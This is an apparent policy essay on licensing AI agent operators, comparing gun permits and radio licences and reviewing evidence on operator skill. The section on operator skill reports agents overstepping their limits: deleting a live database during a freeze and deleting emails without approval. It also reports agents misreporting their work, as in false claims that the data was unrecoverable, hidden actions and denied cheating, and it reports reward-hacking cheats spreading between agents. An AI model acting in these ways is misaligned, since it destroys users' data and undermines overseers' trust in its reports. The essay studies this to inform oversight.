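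People who drive cars or operate cranes can also see most of their mistakes. When a load swings too far or a car skids, the operator learns from it immediately. Some of an AI agent's mistakes are harder to see. A refund to the wrong person may be discovered when the right one complains, but two wrongly merged customer records could go unnoticed for months. People can use an agent every day for a year and become more confident without becoming more skilful, because nobody has told them what went wrong. Regular checks on a sample of the agent's work would probably teach them more than a refresher course.

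Finally, governments count deaths from cranes, aircraft and cars, but none keeps a similar count of the harm that agents do, and a firm that loses £3,000 to botched refunds has little reason to report it. Without that count, nobody could tell whether a licence was working. Agents' logs could eventually provide better data than crane accident reports, but a regulator would need to collect the logs and record whether each operator held a certificate. American investigators often fail to record this for crane accidents, which is one reason the effect of certification is still hard to measure after nearly three decades of exams.

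## Can a licence screen out dangerous users and make others traceable? Firearms and radio

An exam would do little to stop a bookkeeper who invents refunds on purpose, so a licence would have to refuse her or make her traceable. Gun permits are the best-studied attempt to keep a dangerous tool away from people who would misuse it. Radio licences require people to identify themselves when they use a shared technology. This has worked for amateur radio but failed for citizens band.

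### A permit to buy a gun

In most American states, someone who buys a gun from a shop fills in a form at the counter and the dealer sends it to the FBI. The check usually takes minutes, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* (Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues, 2024). If the FBI hasn't finished after three business days, the sale can go ahead. Federal law requires no check when a private individual sells a gun, but 21 states require one for most private handgun sales.

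A permit-to-purchase law requires a buyer to get a permit from the police before she can buy a gun, whether from a shop or from a neighbour. She applies, often gives her fingerprints, and waits while officials search local, state and federal records.

*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) suggests why a permit requirement might work better than a check at the counter. Applicants usually have to appear at a police agency in person, and state databases are better at revealing lesser offences and restraining orders that bar someone from owning a gun. A permit may also deter straw buyers, who have clean records and buy guns for people who would fail the check.

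A safety course teaches people to handle a gun but does not assess whether they should have one. Some permit laws include a course, which makes the effects of training and screening hard to separate.

### Connecticut and Missouri

Connecticut began requiring permits for handguns in 1995. The same law raised the minimum age for buying a handgun from 18 to 21 (HuffPost, *Connecticut Gun Control Law Sharply Reduced Gun-Related Violence, Report Says*) and required eight hours of safety training (Connecticut Public, 2015). Missouri, by contrast, repealed a 1921 law in 2007 that had required handgun buyers to apply in person to their local sheriff.

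Most studies of these changes use synthetic control. Researchers find a weighted mix of other states whose gun deaths closely followed Connecticut's before 1995, and assume that Connecticut would have kept following this mix if it had not changed its law. If the mix later has 5 gun homicides per 100,000 people and Connecticut has 3, the estimated effect is a fall of 40%. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, researchers repeat the exercise for states that did not change their laws.

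The first study of homicides in Connecticut found a 40% fall over the law's first ten years. It compared the state with a "synthetic Connecticut" made up mostly of Rhode Island, with some Maryland and traces of other states, The Independent reported. Rhode Island has few murders, so a couple of unusual years there could have changed the result a lot.

The gun industry's trade association, NSSF (2015), accused the researchers of cherry-picking the years. It has an obvious interest, but the choice of years did affect the result. Daniel Webster, who co-wrote the study, told WTVR (2015) that Connecticut's numbers rebounded after the period he had studied, as gun deaths also rose nationally. A later study, with data up to 2017, estimated the fall at 28%.

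The estimates for Missouri have varied even more:

| Change in the law | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut adopts permits, 1995 | Gun homicides, first ten years | 40% fall |
| Connecticut adopts permits, 1995 | Gun homicides, data to 2017 | 28% fall |
| Missouri repeals permits, 2007 | Gun homicides, data to 2010 | About 25% rise |
| Missouri repeals permits, 2007 | Gun homicides, bracketing method | 17% to 27% rise |
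| Missouri repeals permits, 2007 | Gun homicides, data to 2017 | 47% rise |

The 25% figure comes from Webster's early work on the repeal, which Medical Xpress (2015) summarised. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022), a review of synthetic control studies, includes the highest figure and both Connecticut figures.

The bracketing estimate comes from Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019), in *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design to Address Concerns about History*. A national event, such as the recession, might have affected violent states more than peaceful ones, so they compared Missouri with one group of states that had fewer gun homicides and another that had more. If the event's effect grows or shrinks steadily with a state's level of violence, the true effect of the repeal should lie between the two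 results. Allowing for chance widens the range to 11–35%.

This is probably the most believable figure for Missouri, but it may partly reflect other changes that happened only there, such as the state's 2007 expansion of the right to use deadly force in self-defence. The 47% estimate covers a longer period, in which more could have changed.

Doucette and colleagues found a similar pattern in hospital records. They estimated that admissions for gun injuries fell by 32.3% in Maryland after it adopted permits in 2013, and rose by 35.7% in Missouri after the repeal. The Maryland result is surprising, because murders in Baltimore, the state's largest city, jumped in 2015. Maryland's permit law also banned many semi-automatic rifles, so permits may not explain the whole decline.

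These studies are less independent of each other than they might appear. Degli Esposti and colleagues note that all four synthetic control studies of permits covered only Connecticut and Missouri, and that a handful of researchers wrote most of the gun studies that use this method. Webster is also an author of the bracketing study and the hospital study.

Siegel made a broader comparison, covering 48 states from 1976 to 2022. Laws requiring a permit for every gun were associated with 18.3% fewer gun homicides, with a plausible range of 2% to 32%. Total homicides were 15.4% lower and killings by other means didn't change significantly, so people who couldn't get a gun don't seem to have switched to other weapons. But only seven states had such laws, and Siegel acknowledges that states where killings were already low or falling may have been more likely to pass them.

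The research organisation RAND has reviewed this evidence for a decade. The final planned edition of its review, published in January, draws on 207 studies of gun policy. RAND (2026) reports "increased confidence" that permit laws may reduce homicides, but it rates the evidence as "limited", according to Napoletano (2026) in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*. That is the weakest rating RAND gives when it thinks a law may have an effect, and it gives the same rating to the evidence that permits reduce mass shootings.

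### Which part of the permit does the work?

The best clue comes from Missouri, whose old law required no safety course. If the repeal did cause more killings, it did so by removing the screening, the visit to the sheriff or the delay. This makes sense, because poor training rarely leads to murder.

The delay probably matters more for suicide, since suicidal thoughts often pass. *Effects of changes in permit-to-purchase handgun laws in Connecticut and Missouri* estimated that Connecticut's law reduced gun suicides by 15.4%. A delay would do much less to stop someone planning a fraud, who can apply a month early.

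It is less clear that a police permit works better than a check at the counter. Siegel found no fall in gun homicides where states had extended counter checks to private sales without requiring permits. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* also found no sign that background-check laws reduced gun homicides. But according to Napoletano, RAND rates the evidence for counter checks as "moderate", higher than its rating for permits.

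Enforcement may explain some of the disagreement. Degli Esposti and colleagues report that gun owners in Washington state held an "I will not comply" rally when the state's law on private sales took effect, and that many county law enforcement officials in Colorado said they wouldn't enforce Colorado's.

In 2012 Michigan stopped requiring permits for purchases from dealers, who still had to run the federal check, but kept them for private sales. Doucette and colleagues found no clear change in gun injuries, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise of 10%. Missouri's repeal, by contrast, left private sales with no check. Checking sales that would otherwise go unchecked plausibly matters more than making an existing check stricter. If so, a basic check at every company that supplies AI agents would be worth more than a very thorough one at a single company.

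### What gun training adds

There is much less evidence for mandatory training. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence on training requirements as inconclusive.

Since 1986, new hunters in Norway have had to pass a 30-hour course with theory and practice, and since 1990 anyone who wants a shotgun has needed police permission. Gjertsen, Leenaars and Vollrath (2013), in *Mixed Impact of Firearms Restrictions on Fatal Firearm Injuries in Males*, looked for changes in the trend of deaths after each rule. Fatal gun accidents among men fell by about 90% between 1969 and 2009, but they could not show that the course had contributed. They warn that this result is inconclusive because only a few men a year were dying in gun accidents by the 1980s, and they mention a more favourable study of Sweden's hunting exam. The police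 permit rule was followed by fewer gun suicides.

*Using virtual reality to understand gun owner decision-making* (Crifasi, Wical and colleagues, 2025) reports that gun assaults rose by 32% in four US states that stopped requiring a permit, and with it training with live ammunition, to carry a concealed gun. The loss of training could explain the rise, but so could the loss of the permit.

Crifasi and colleagues also point out that no state tests whether people who carry guns make good decisions about using them. They built a simulation of a shop and put ten gun owners through a shoplifting incident and an armed robbery. Nobody drew a gun on the shoplifter, and five fired at the robber. Eight of the ten had a military or police background, so the results may not apply to ordinary owners. But the simulation suggests that an examiner could test judgement safely, which a practical exam for agent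 operators would also need to do.

### Home-made guns

A permit system depends on people getting their guns from someone who checks for a permit. American federal law lets people make a gun for their own use without a licence, and for years companies sold kits of nearly finished parts with no serial number and no background check. Police normally trace a gun by following its serial number from the manufacturer to the dealer to the first buyer, which they can't do with a home-made gun.

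Police recovered about 1,600 suspected home-made guns in 2017 and more than 27,000 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, though some of the increase reflects better reporting. In 2022 the bureau began treating many kits for making guns at home as guns, so the kits need serial numbers and buyers need a background check. The Supreme Court upheld that rule in 2025. The rule does little about people who 3D-print the parts themselves.

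Home-made guns are still a small share of the guns that American police recover. Japan has one of the world's strictest gun licensing systems, with a written exam, a shooting test and police interviews, yet in 2022 a man killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a gun he had built. But very few people in Japan die from gunshots in a typical year, because building a gun takes effort and most people who might misuse one never try to build one.

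This kind of rule is less suited to agents than to guns, because a downloaded copy of an open-weight model is exactly as good as the original, while a home-made gun is usually worse than a bought one.

### Amateur radio

Amateur radio operators, or "hams", talk to each other across a town or around the world for fun. They can build their own transmitters and use up to 1,500 watts of power, which is enough to disrupt other people's communications over a wide area. Regulators can't approve every home-built transmitter, so they test the person instead. In the United States the FCC, which regulates radio, issues three classes of licence:

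| Class | Written exam | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | 35 questions, 26 to pass | All amateur bands above 30 MHz, which mostly carry local conversations, and small parts of the short-wave bands |
| General | Another 35 questions, 26 to pass | Most of the short-wave bands, which can reach other continents |
| Amateur Extra | Another 50 questions, 37 to pass | All the remaining amateur frequencies |

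Experienced radio amateurs run the exams as volunteers, so the system costs the government little. They publish all the possible questions with the answers, so a determined candidate can memorise them. The licence lasts ten years, and people can renew it without another exam.

Each licence comes with a call sign, a short code that the operator must transmit at least every ten minutes and at the end of each conversation. Anyone can look it up in a public database and find the holder's name and address. Amateurs aren't allowed to encrypt their conversations, so anyone who hears one can tell who is speaking and what they are saying.

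The rules let an unlicensed visitor speak over an amateur station as long as a licensed person, called the control operator, is in charge of the transmission. The control operator and the station's owner are both responsible for obeying the rules. One licence holder at the ten-person firm could take responsibility for unlicensed colleagues in the same way.

Volunteers also do much of the enforcement. Since 2019 the national amateur radio association has run a monitoring programme under an agreement with the FCC. Trained members listen to the bands, record violations and remind people of the rules. They send serious cases to the FCC, which can issue fines or take away a licence.

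This suits a hobby like amateur radio for two reasons. First, listeners can locate a transmitter by finding the signal's direction from two places and seeing where the lines cross on a map, which some amateurs do as a sport. Second, interference mostly annoys other amateurs, so the people best able to catch an offender have a personal reason to do it.

The amateur radio licence can't guarantee good judgement. In 2022 the FCC proposed fining a licensed amateur $34,000 for transmitting on a frequency that crews were using to fight a wildfire in Idaho. No study seems to have measured how much interference the exam prevents, so amateur radio is better evidence that a community can police itself than that its exam works.

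### Citizens band radio

The FCC also created citizens band (CB), a much simpler service for the general public to talk over short distances. People needed a licence and a call sign but didn't have to pass an exam, so the licence was closer to compulsory registration.

This worked well enough while few people used CB. In the early 1970s fewer than a million Americans had a licence. Then the oil crisis of 1973 brought fuel shortages and a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Lorry drivers used CB to tell each other where to find fuel and where the police were waiting, and ordinary motorists soon joined in. By the late 1970s there were more than ten million licences, and some estimates put the number of sets in use at 20 million or more. A great many people broke the law by never applying, but the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many, because one licence could cover a family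 with several sets.

The FCC tried to keep up by making the licence easier to get. In 1975 it cut the fee from $20 to $4. Hundreds of thousands of applications were soon arriving each month, and in 1976 it let buyers fill in their own temporary permit, make up a call sign from their initials and postcode, and start talking immediately. Many people did not bother even with this. They went by nicknames, or "handles", and used illegal amplifiers to talk over longer distances.

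In 1982 Congress allowed the FCC to drop individual CB licences, and the FCC did so in 1983. It in effect replaced a licence for the person with approval of the product. CB radios still had to meet technical standards, normally including a 4-watt limit, and users still had to follow operating rules.

Shops could sell a CB radio without seeing a licence, so buyers were trusted to send in a form afterwards. Those who didn't were very unlikely to be caught, since many used false names and broadcast while driving on the motorway. Gun permit rules instead require the seller to check for a permit. An agent licence could work the same way if AI companies refused to connect agents whose operators had no licence, as both detailed proposals for user licences suggest.

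The FCC now bases some licence requirements on a radio's power. Anyone can use a two-way radio of up to 2 watts without a licence, but a set of up to 50 watts needs one, which costs $35, involves no exam and covers a whole family. A similar rule for AI agents would let anyone run one with a £500 daily limit but require registration for a higher limit.

### What would be an agent's call sign?

The nearest equivalent to a radio call sign would be an identifier that an agent sends with every request and that can be traced to a registered operator. The identifier would need a digital signature, because anyone can copy a plain code, and any agents the first agent created would have to carry the same identifier. The register should be less open than the one for amateur radio, because a list of names, addresses and agents would help criminals choose whom to attack. It would be safer to release a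 name only when the police or a court had good reason to ask, or when a victim needed to make a claim.

It is harder to say who would monitor AI agents. An AI company can monitor an agent that uses its servers. A bank can see the agent's payments, and a website's operator can see the pages it visits and the forms it fills in. But none of them sees everything, and other people who run agents see nothing. Nobody outside the ten-person firm could notice its agent merging the wrong customer records. Firms couldn't solve this by making their agents' work public, as radio amateurs do with their conversations, because the work contains customers' private details.

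Radio amateurs also notice interference at once and can look for its source, whereas someone whose refund went to a stranger may not know that an agent was involved. Volunteer monitoring would probably work best on shared platforms where agents are a visible nuisance. For example, people who maintain free software would have a good reason to report an agent that kept flooding them with false bug reports, and an identifier would give them somebody to complain to.

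Tracing would also be more useful against some offenders than others. The bookkeeper who sends invented refunds to a friend has a job and a reputation to lose, so knowing her name is attached to every payment might well stop her. A criminal gang abroad could use a stolen identity or pay someone with a clean record to register, just as criminals use straw buyers to get guns. However, an AI company can shut off a misused account remotely, while police have to find a gun bought this way before they can seize it.

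### What could screening reveal?

Gun checks work, to the extent that they do, because past violence helps predict future violence. The police can look for convictions and restraining orders. A similar check for AI agents would look for convictions for fraud, hacking or stalking, and for accounts that AI companies had closed for misuse. It would catch some repeat offenders, but not first offenders or people whose crimes were never discovered. The identity checks that some AI companies already make can't reveal what a person intends.

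Checks also produce many false alarms when few applicants are dangerous. Suppose a million people apply to run agents with dangerous permissions and 1,000 of them intend serious harm. A check that flags 30% of those 1,000 and only 1% of everyone else would flag 300 dangerous applicants and 9,990 harmless ones, or about 33 harmless people for every dangerous one. Refusing everyone flagged would be hard to justify when many need agents for their jobs. It would be fairer to ask them more questions or start them with tighter limits, and to let them appeal.

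The same figures give a rough estimate for deliberate misuse, if the 1,000 would each do equal harm. Refusing the 30% whom the check identifies would prevent 15% of the harm if half of them found another agent. If traceability deterred one in ten of the 70% who passed, it would prevent another 7%, for a total of 22%. These numbers are invented, but the total depends heavily on whether people can find a substitute. If everyone whom the scheme refused or deterred could download an equally good agent and run it anonymously, the total would fall to zero.

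## Does operator skill change how often AI agents cause harm?

Licensing can prevent only the accidents that a better operator could have prevented. Its estimated effect on accidents therefore depends heavily on what share of them these are (the operator share), and nearly all the evidence about that share is indirect. No published study seems to have compared how often trained and untrained people have accidents with the same agent. The available evidence consists of a few well-documented accidents, usage records from one popular coding agent, some small experiments on catching agents' mistakes, and older research on other kinds of software.

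### Four accidents

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

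A trained operator would have known that an agent told to freeze changes can still make them unless its access is removed, and might have kept the agent away from the live database or at least made a separate backup. Lemkin doubted that more experience would have prevented the deletion, but said he would have challenged the agent's claim that the data was gone. Replit changed the product instead, automatically separating test databases from live ones and starting work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

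The second case, from December 2025, involved Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon denies that AI was to blame. It calls the cause "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says the problem affected one cost-tracking service in one region. According to The Decoder, the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

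If Amazon is right, a careful operator could have prevented this accident by checking the agent's permissions first. But Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the user. The engineer may also not have known that her permissions were too broad, in which case whoever set them made the mistake. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which is a control on the organisation.

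The third accident happened to an expert, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she agreed. It started deleting them. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that her inbox probably overfilled the agent's working memory. When that happens, the software replaces older material with a rough summary, and her instruction was lost. She twice ordered the agent to stop from her phone, then ran to the computer and shut it down by hand.

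Yue had tested the agent on a small inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She called moving straight from that inbox to her real one a "rookie mistake". A trained OpenClaw user could have saved the instruction in a file that isn't lost in the summarising, or denied the agent permission to delete emails. A trained user might also have known that OpenClaw stops when it receives a message containing only the word "stop".

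Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, asks what hope the rest of us have if somebody in Yue's position can get this wrong. Her mistake concerned one product's quirks, not AI in general, so there may be more hope than the question suggests. A beginner who had read a page of instructions and practised stopping the agent might have done better. The developers could also have made the agent unable to delete an email without a click from the user.

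The Daily Star mentions another OpenClaw user, a software engineer whose agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages. He could have limited whom it could contact, and the product could have paused after the first ten messages.

OpenAI's expertise didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 either.

A skilled operator could plausibly have prevented three of the four smaller accidents and shortened the fourth, and a safer product could probably have prevented all four. But we can't judge what is typical from four cases that happened to attract journalists. All four also involved people who work in technology. This could mean that skill offers little protection, or just that such people were the first to give agents broad permissions.

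### Larger collections

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, mostly on programming sites. An AI system sorted the reports, and nobody has verified the events. About 17% involved destructive actions such as deleting files. Users suffered negligible or minor harm in 79% of cases and severe harm in 3.4%, or 121 reports. The operator share is a fraction of harm, not of incidents, so those 121 reports probably matter more to it than the thousands of minor ones. The collection doesn't record how skilled the operators were or how many people used agents without trouble.

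METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' wishes. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and did something to hide it, and in five, its actions might have fooled a user who looked closely. But none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

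This is encouraging for operator training, because people can learn to read logs. But finding a deletion in a log doesn't restore the files, and software can do much of the reading. METR also chose the cases it found interesting and relied mostly on AI companies' disclosures.

### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest dataset on operators' behaviour. It covers millions of interactions, many of them with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can choose to approve everything automatically.

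New users auto-approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

Experienced users give agents more freedom and also interrupt them more often. Anthropic's explanation is that they supervise differently. A beginner who approves each action seldom needs to interrupt, because she can refuse a bad one before it happens, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch and step in. The Decoder is more sceptical, pointing out that experienced users grant much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

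Users who turn on automatic approval aren't necessarily less careful, because people can also approve each step by hand without paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the inattention that Feng and colleagues feared, and calls it "approval fatigue". Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an approval rate of 93%. That rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because if 7% of the requests were bad, a perfectly careful user would also approve 93%. An experienced user may also have put the agent in a sealed environment where it can't do much damage, and then sensibly stopped reading every request.

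These figures don't measure how many mistakes users caught or missed. People who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product, and they may give it harder tasks that need more correction. Anthropic adds that some of the change may come from people adjusting a default setting they never wanted.

Programmers also have an advantage over the bookkeeper because they can usually restore an earlier version of their work. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only for those would interrupt its user about eight times in every 1,000 actions, few enough for the user to read each request properly. At the ten-person firm, though, nearly every refund would need approval.

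### Can people catch an agent's mistakes?

*Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) comes closest to measuring which skills matter. The experiment gave 36 people six programming tasks each to do with an AI agent. Two tasks contained a hidden defect, two an obvious one and two none. People who rated their Python programming skills higher supervised the agent more effectively, but those with more experience of AI agents did not resolve more defects.

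If this result holds elsewhere, it weakens the case for an operator's exam. The bookkeeper's knowledge of bookkeeping might do more to prevent a wrong refund than anything she could learn about agents in general. But 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from experience, and experience isn't the same as training, because someone can delegate work to agents every day without being taught what to check.

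*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and must supervise agents while they work. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) began their oversight even earlier, when they configured the agent and planned the task. Their methods were improvised and kept changing, so an examiner would have trouble specifying the correct ones.

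Psychologists studied the same problem before AI agents existed. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that usually pointed out problems. When the aid missed a problem, students using it caught the problem only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments.

Skitka and colleagues (2000) then found that teaching people about over-reliance made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the aid, but no less likely to miss a problem it hadn't flagged. Having two people do the task instead of one didn't help. Nothing on the bookkeeper's screen would have flagged her wrongly merged customer records, so they are the kind of problem that training didn't help people notice.

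Seeing an agent fail may make operators more careful than warnings do. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) found that people who saw an automated aid make mistakes during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis. A practical exam in a simulated firm could therefore have the agent fail in front of every candidate.

Even after a fairly long course, people can still rely too much on AI. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed patients with help from ChatGPT. When some of its recommendations contained deliberate errors, the doctors' accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower than when none did. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the doctors might have done even worse without the course.

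### Short courses on phishing

For years, companies have trained employees to recognise phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or revealing a password. This training resembles a short licence course because it teaches ordinary office workers to watch for a rare danger while they are busy with something else.

In an early trial with 515 people at an American university, Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues (2009) found that those who received training were still less likely to fall for a fake email 28 days later.

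Larger trials of phishing training have had disappointing results. Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Employees who got training after clicking on a bad link had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than those who got none. Having recently taken the compulsory annual course made no significant difference. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page. Those who completed an interactive version did better later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

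Daniele Lain and colleagues (2022) studied more than 14,000 employees at one company for 15 months and found that training people after they clicked on a phishing email could make them more likely to fall for later ones. Warnings at the top of suspicious emails helped, which again favours changing the product over training its users.

An exam would force people to finish the course, but the employees in these trials probably already knew that they shouldn't click on strange links. The trials mostly concern the licence effect, and they fit the low guess of 0.1 that the crane and car results suggested.

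### What operators control

Operators' choices can matter even if courses produce poor results. In some experiments, the same agents behaved very differently when their instructions were changed.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models cybersecurity puzzles under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, the models cheated in 33.0% of cases, for example by looking up a published solution. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, the rate fell by about 74%, to 8.5%. However, eight models still produced cheated answers, and in four the instruction increased cheating.

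The 74% figure comes from one kind of fault in an artificial test, so it doesn't measure the share of harm due to operators. Nobody checked whether trained people write stricter instructions than untrained people. A developer could also add the same sentences to every task, so the bookkeeper wouldn't need to know them.

Operators also decide which agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

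A good operator would therefore remove a rejected cheat from the shared record instead of just marking it as wrong. Few people would guess this, so a course could usefully teach it. But it is new and might not be true of next year's models.

Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is an obvious precaution that doesn't work well. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models tested would not admit to cheating. UK AISI, the government institute that ran the tests, found the cheating by having another AI system read the full log of each model's reasoning and actions. It treats its figures as lower bounds because that system may have missed some cases. An operator, like an accreditor, should rely on the log instead of the agent's answer.

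### The model's share

The choice of model can make an even bigger difference than the instructions. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. On the same 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, nearly 80 times as often.

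In one example of cheating from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent asked to free up storage space shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times, so the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance.

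A firm that switched from the worst model to the best could therefore avoid a lot of trouble without training anybody. In some firms the operator chooses the model, and a licence course could teach operators to look up results like these. At the ten-person firm, however, the company that packaged the agent chose it.

The tracker can't show how much operators matter, because Gray Swan varied only the models and no human was there to notice the file disappearing. A large difference between models also doesn't mean that operators matter less, since a better model and a better operator might each have prevented the same accident.

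The tracker's figures do help to show how far better agents could raise the operator share. Suppose a firm gives an agent 1,000 tasks, and bad instructions cause 20 accidents whichever model it uses. Suppose also that every cheat causes one more accident of the same size, and that no operator could stop it. With the rates from Gray Swan's test, the results would be:

| | Model that cheats in 0.8% of runs | Model that cheats in 62.8% of runs |
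|---|---|---|
| Accidents from cheating | 8 | 628 |
| Accidents from bad instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 28 | 648 |
| Operator share | 71% | 3% |

These assumptions are too simple, because most cheats do little damage and operators can prevent some of them. But the table shows that the share of accidents that are the operator's fault can rise steeply while the total number of accidents falls. In a few years, supporters of licensing could truthfully say that operators are to blame for most accidents, even if agents have become too safe for an exam to be worth the trouble.

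### When skill makes things worse

Skill in running agents can also help a criminal, as it would help the bookkeeper with her invented refunds.

The best experiment on whether AI helps unskilled people do something dangerous is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In this trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that imitate parts of the work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

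Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance. People with AI got further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks together suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

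We can learn little from the trial about what training adds, because everyone had four hours of instruction in using AI models before it started. People who used the models more did no better on the one task for which the researchers compared use with performance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the participants may have lacked the skill to use the models well, and that more proficient novices might achieve more. If so, a course that taught people to get more out of an AI model would slightly increase the danger from the few who meant harm.

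That is a reason for a licence course to concentrate on how to limit and stop agents, since those skills are of little use to a criminal. Teaching more probably adds little risk, because anyone can find advice on using AI models online. In the trial, the models answered questions while people did the work by hand. Agents in late 2026 do far more of the work themselves, at least on computer tasks, so a criminal may now need less skill than the trial's novices did.

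### A rough operator share

For accidents, the evidence is consistent with a wide range of guesses. The four cases and the experiment with stricter instructions suggest that good operators could prevent a substantial fraction of the harm, but the cockpit studies suggest that they would still miss many mistakes, especially when nothing alerts them. An operator share between 0.2 and 0.6 seems reasonable for people who control an agent's permissions as well as its task. The share would be lower for the bookkeeper, who only types the instructions.

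The table uses the earlier guesses of 0.1 for the licence effect and 0.6 for coverage. The last column gives the yearly accident losses at which a 10-hour course would pay for itself.

| Operator share | Reduction in accidents | Break-even harm per licence holder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% | About £16,700 |
| 0.4 | 2.4% | About £8,300 |
| 0.6 | 3.6% | About £5,600 |

Even if operators account for the highest assumed share of harm, the estimated reduction is small, so a better course would increase it more than assuming a larger share would.

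### The missing study

A randomised trial could replace most of this guesswork. Researchers would randomly split ordinary office workers into two groups and train only one group. Both groups, along with a third group of people with a long record of running agents safely, would use the same agent on the same realistic tasks. Assessors who didn't know which group each person belonged to would count the incidents and estimate the damage.

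The third group would make it possible to estimate the operator share. Imagine that the untrained group causes £100 of harm per task, the trained group £90 and the experts £60. Operators as good as the experts could have prevented £40 of the £100, so the operator share is at least 0.4. The course prevented £10 of that £40, which gives a licence effect of 0.25. Since expertise can't be randomly assigned, some of the £40 might reflect natural caution that no course could teach.

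The trial would have to be fairly large. If untrained people had an incident in 5% of tasks and the course cut this to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 tasks per person, that means at least 340 people in each group, and probably more, because one person's results tend to be similar across tasks. Researchers could use fewer people if they planted faults, such as customers who share a surname, so that more tasks could go wrong.

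Researchers should also repeat the tasks six months later with a newer model, to see whether the training still helps. A fourth group could get no training but use an agent that has a spending limit and pauses before any irreversible action. If that group had fewer incidents than the trained group, a regulator would have a good reason to regulate the product first.

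## Can a licence be enforced when models and agent software are free to download?

A course can only help the people who take it. The earlier figure of 0.6 for coverage (the share of preventable harm that comes from operators the licence reaches) was a guess. To improve it, we need to know how easily people can run a capable agent without dealing with anyone who would ask for a licence.

### How far behind are the free models?

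The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through a company's servers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

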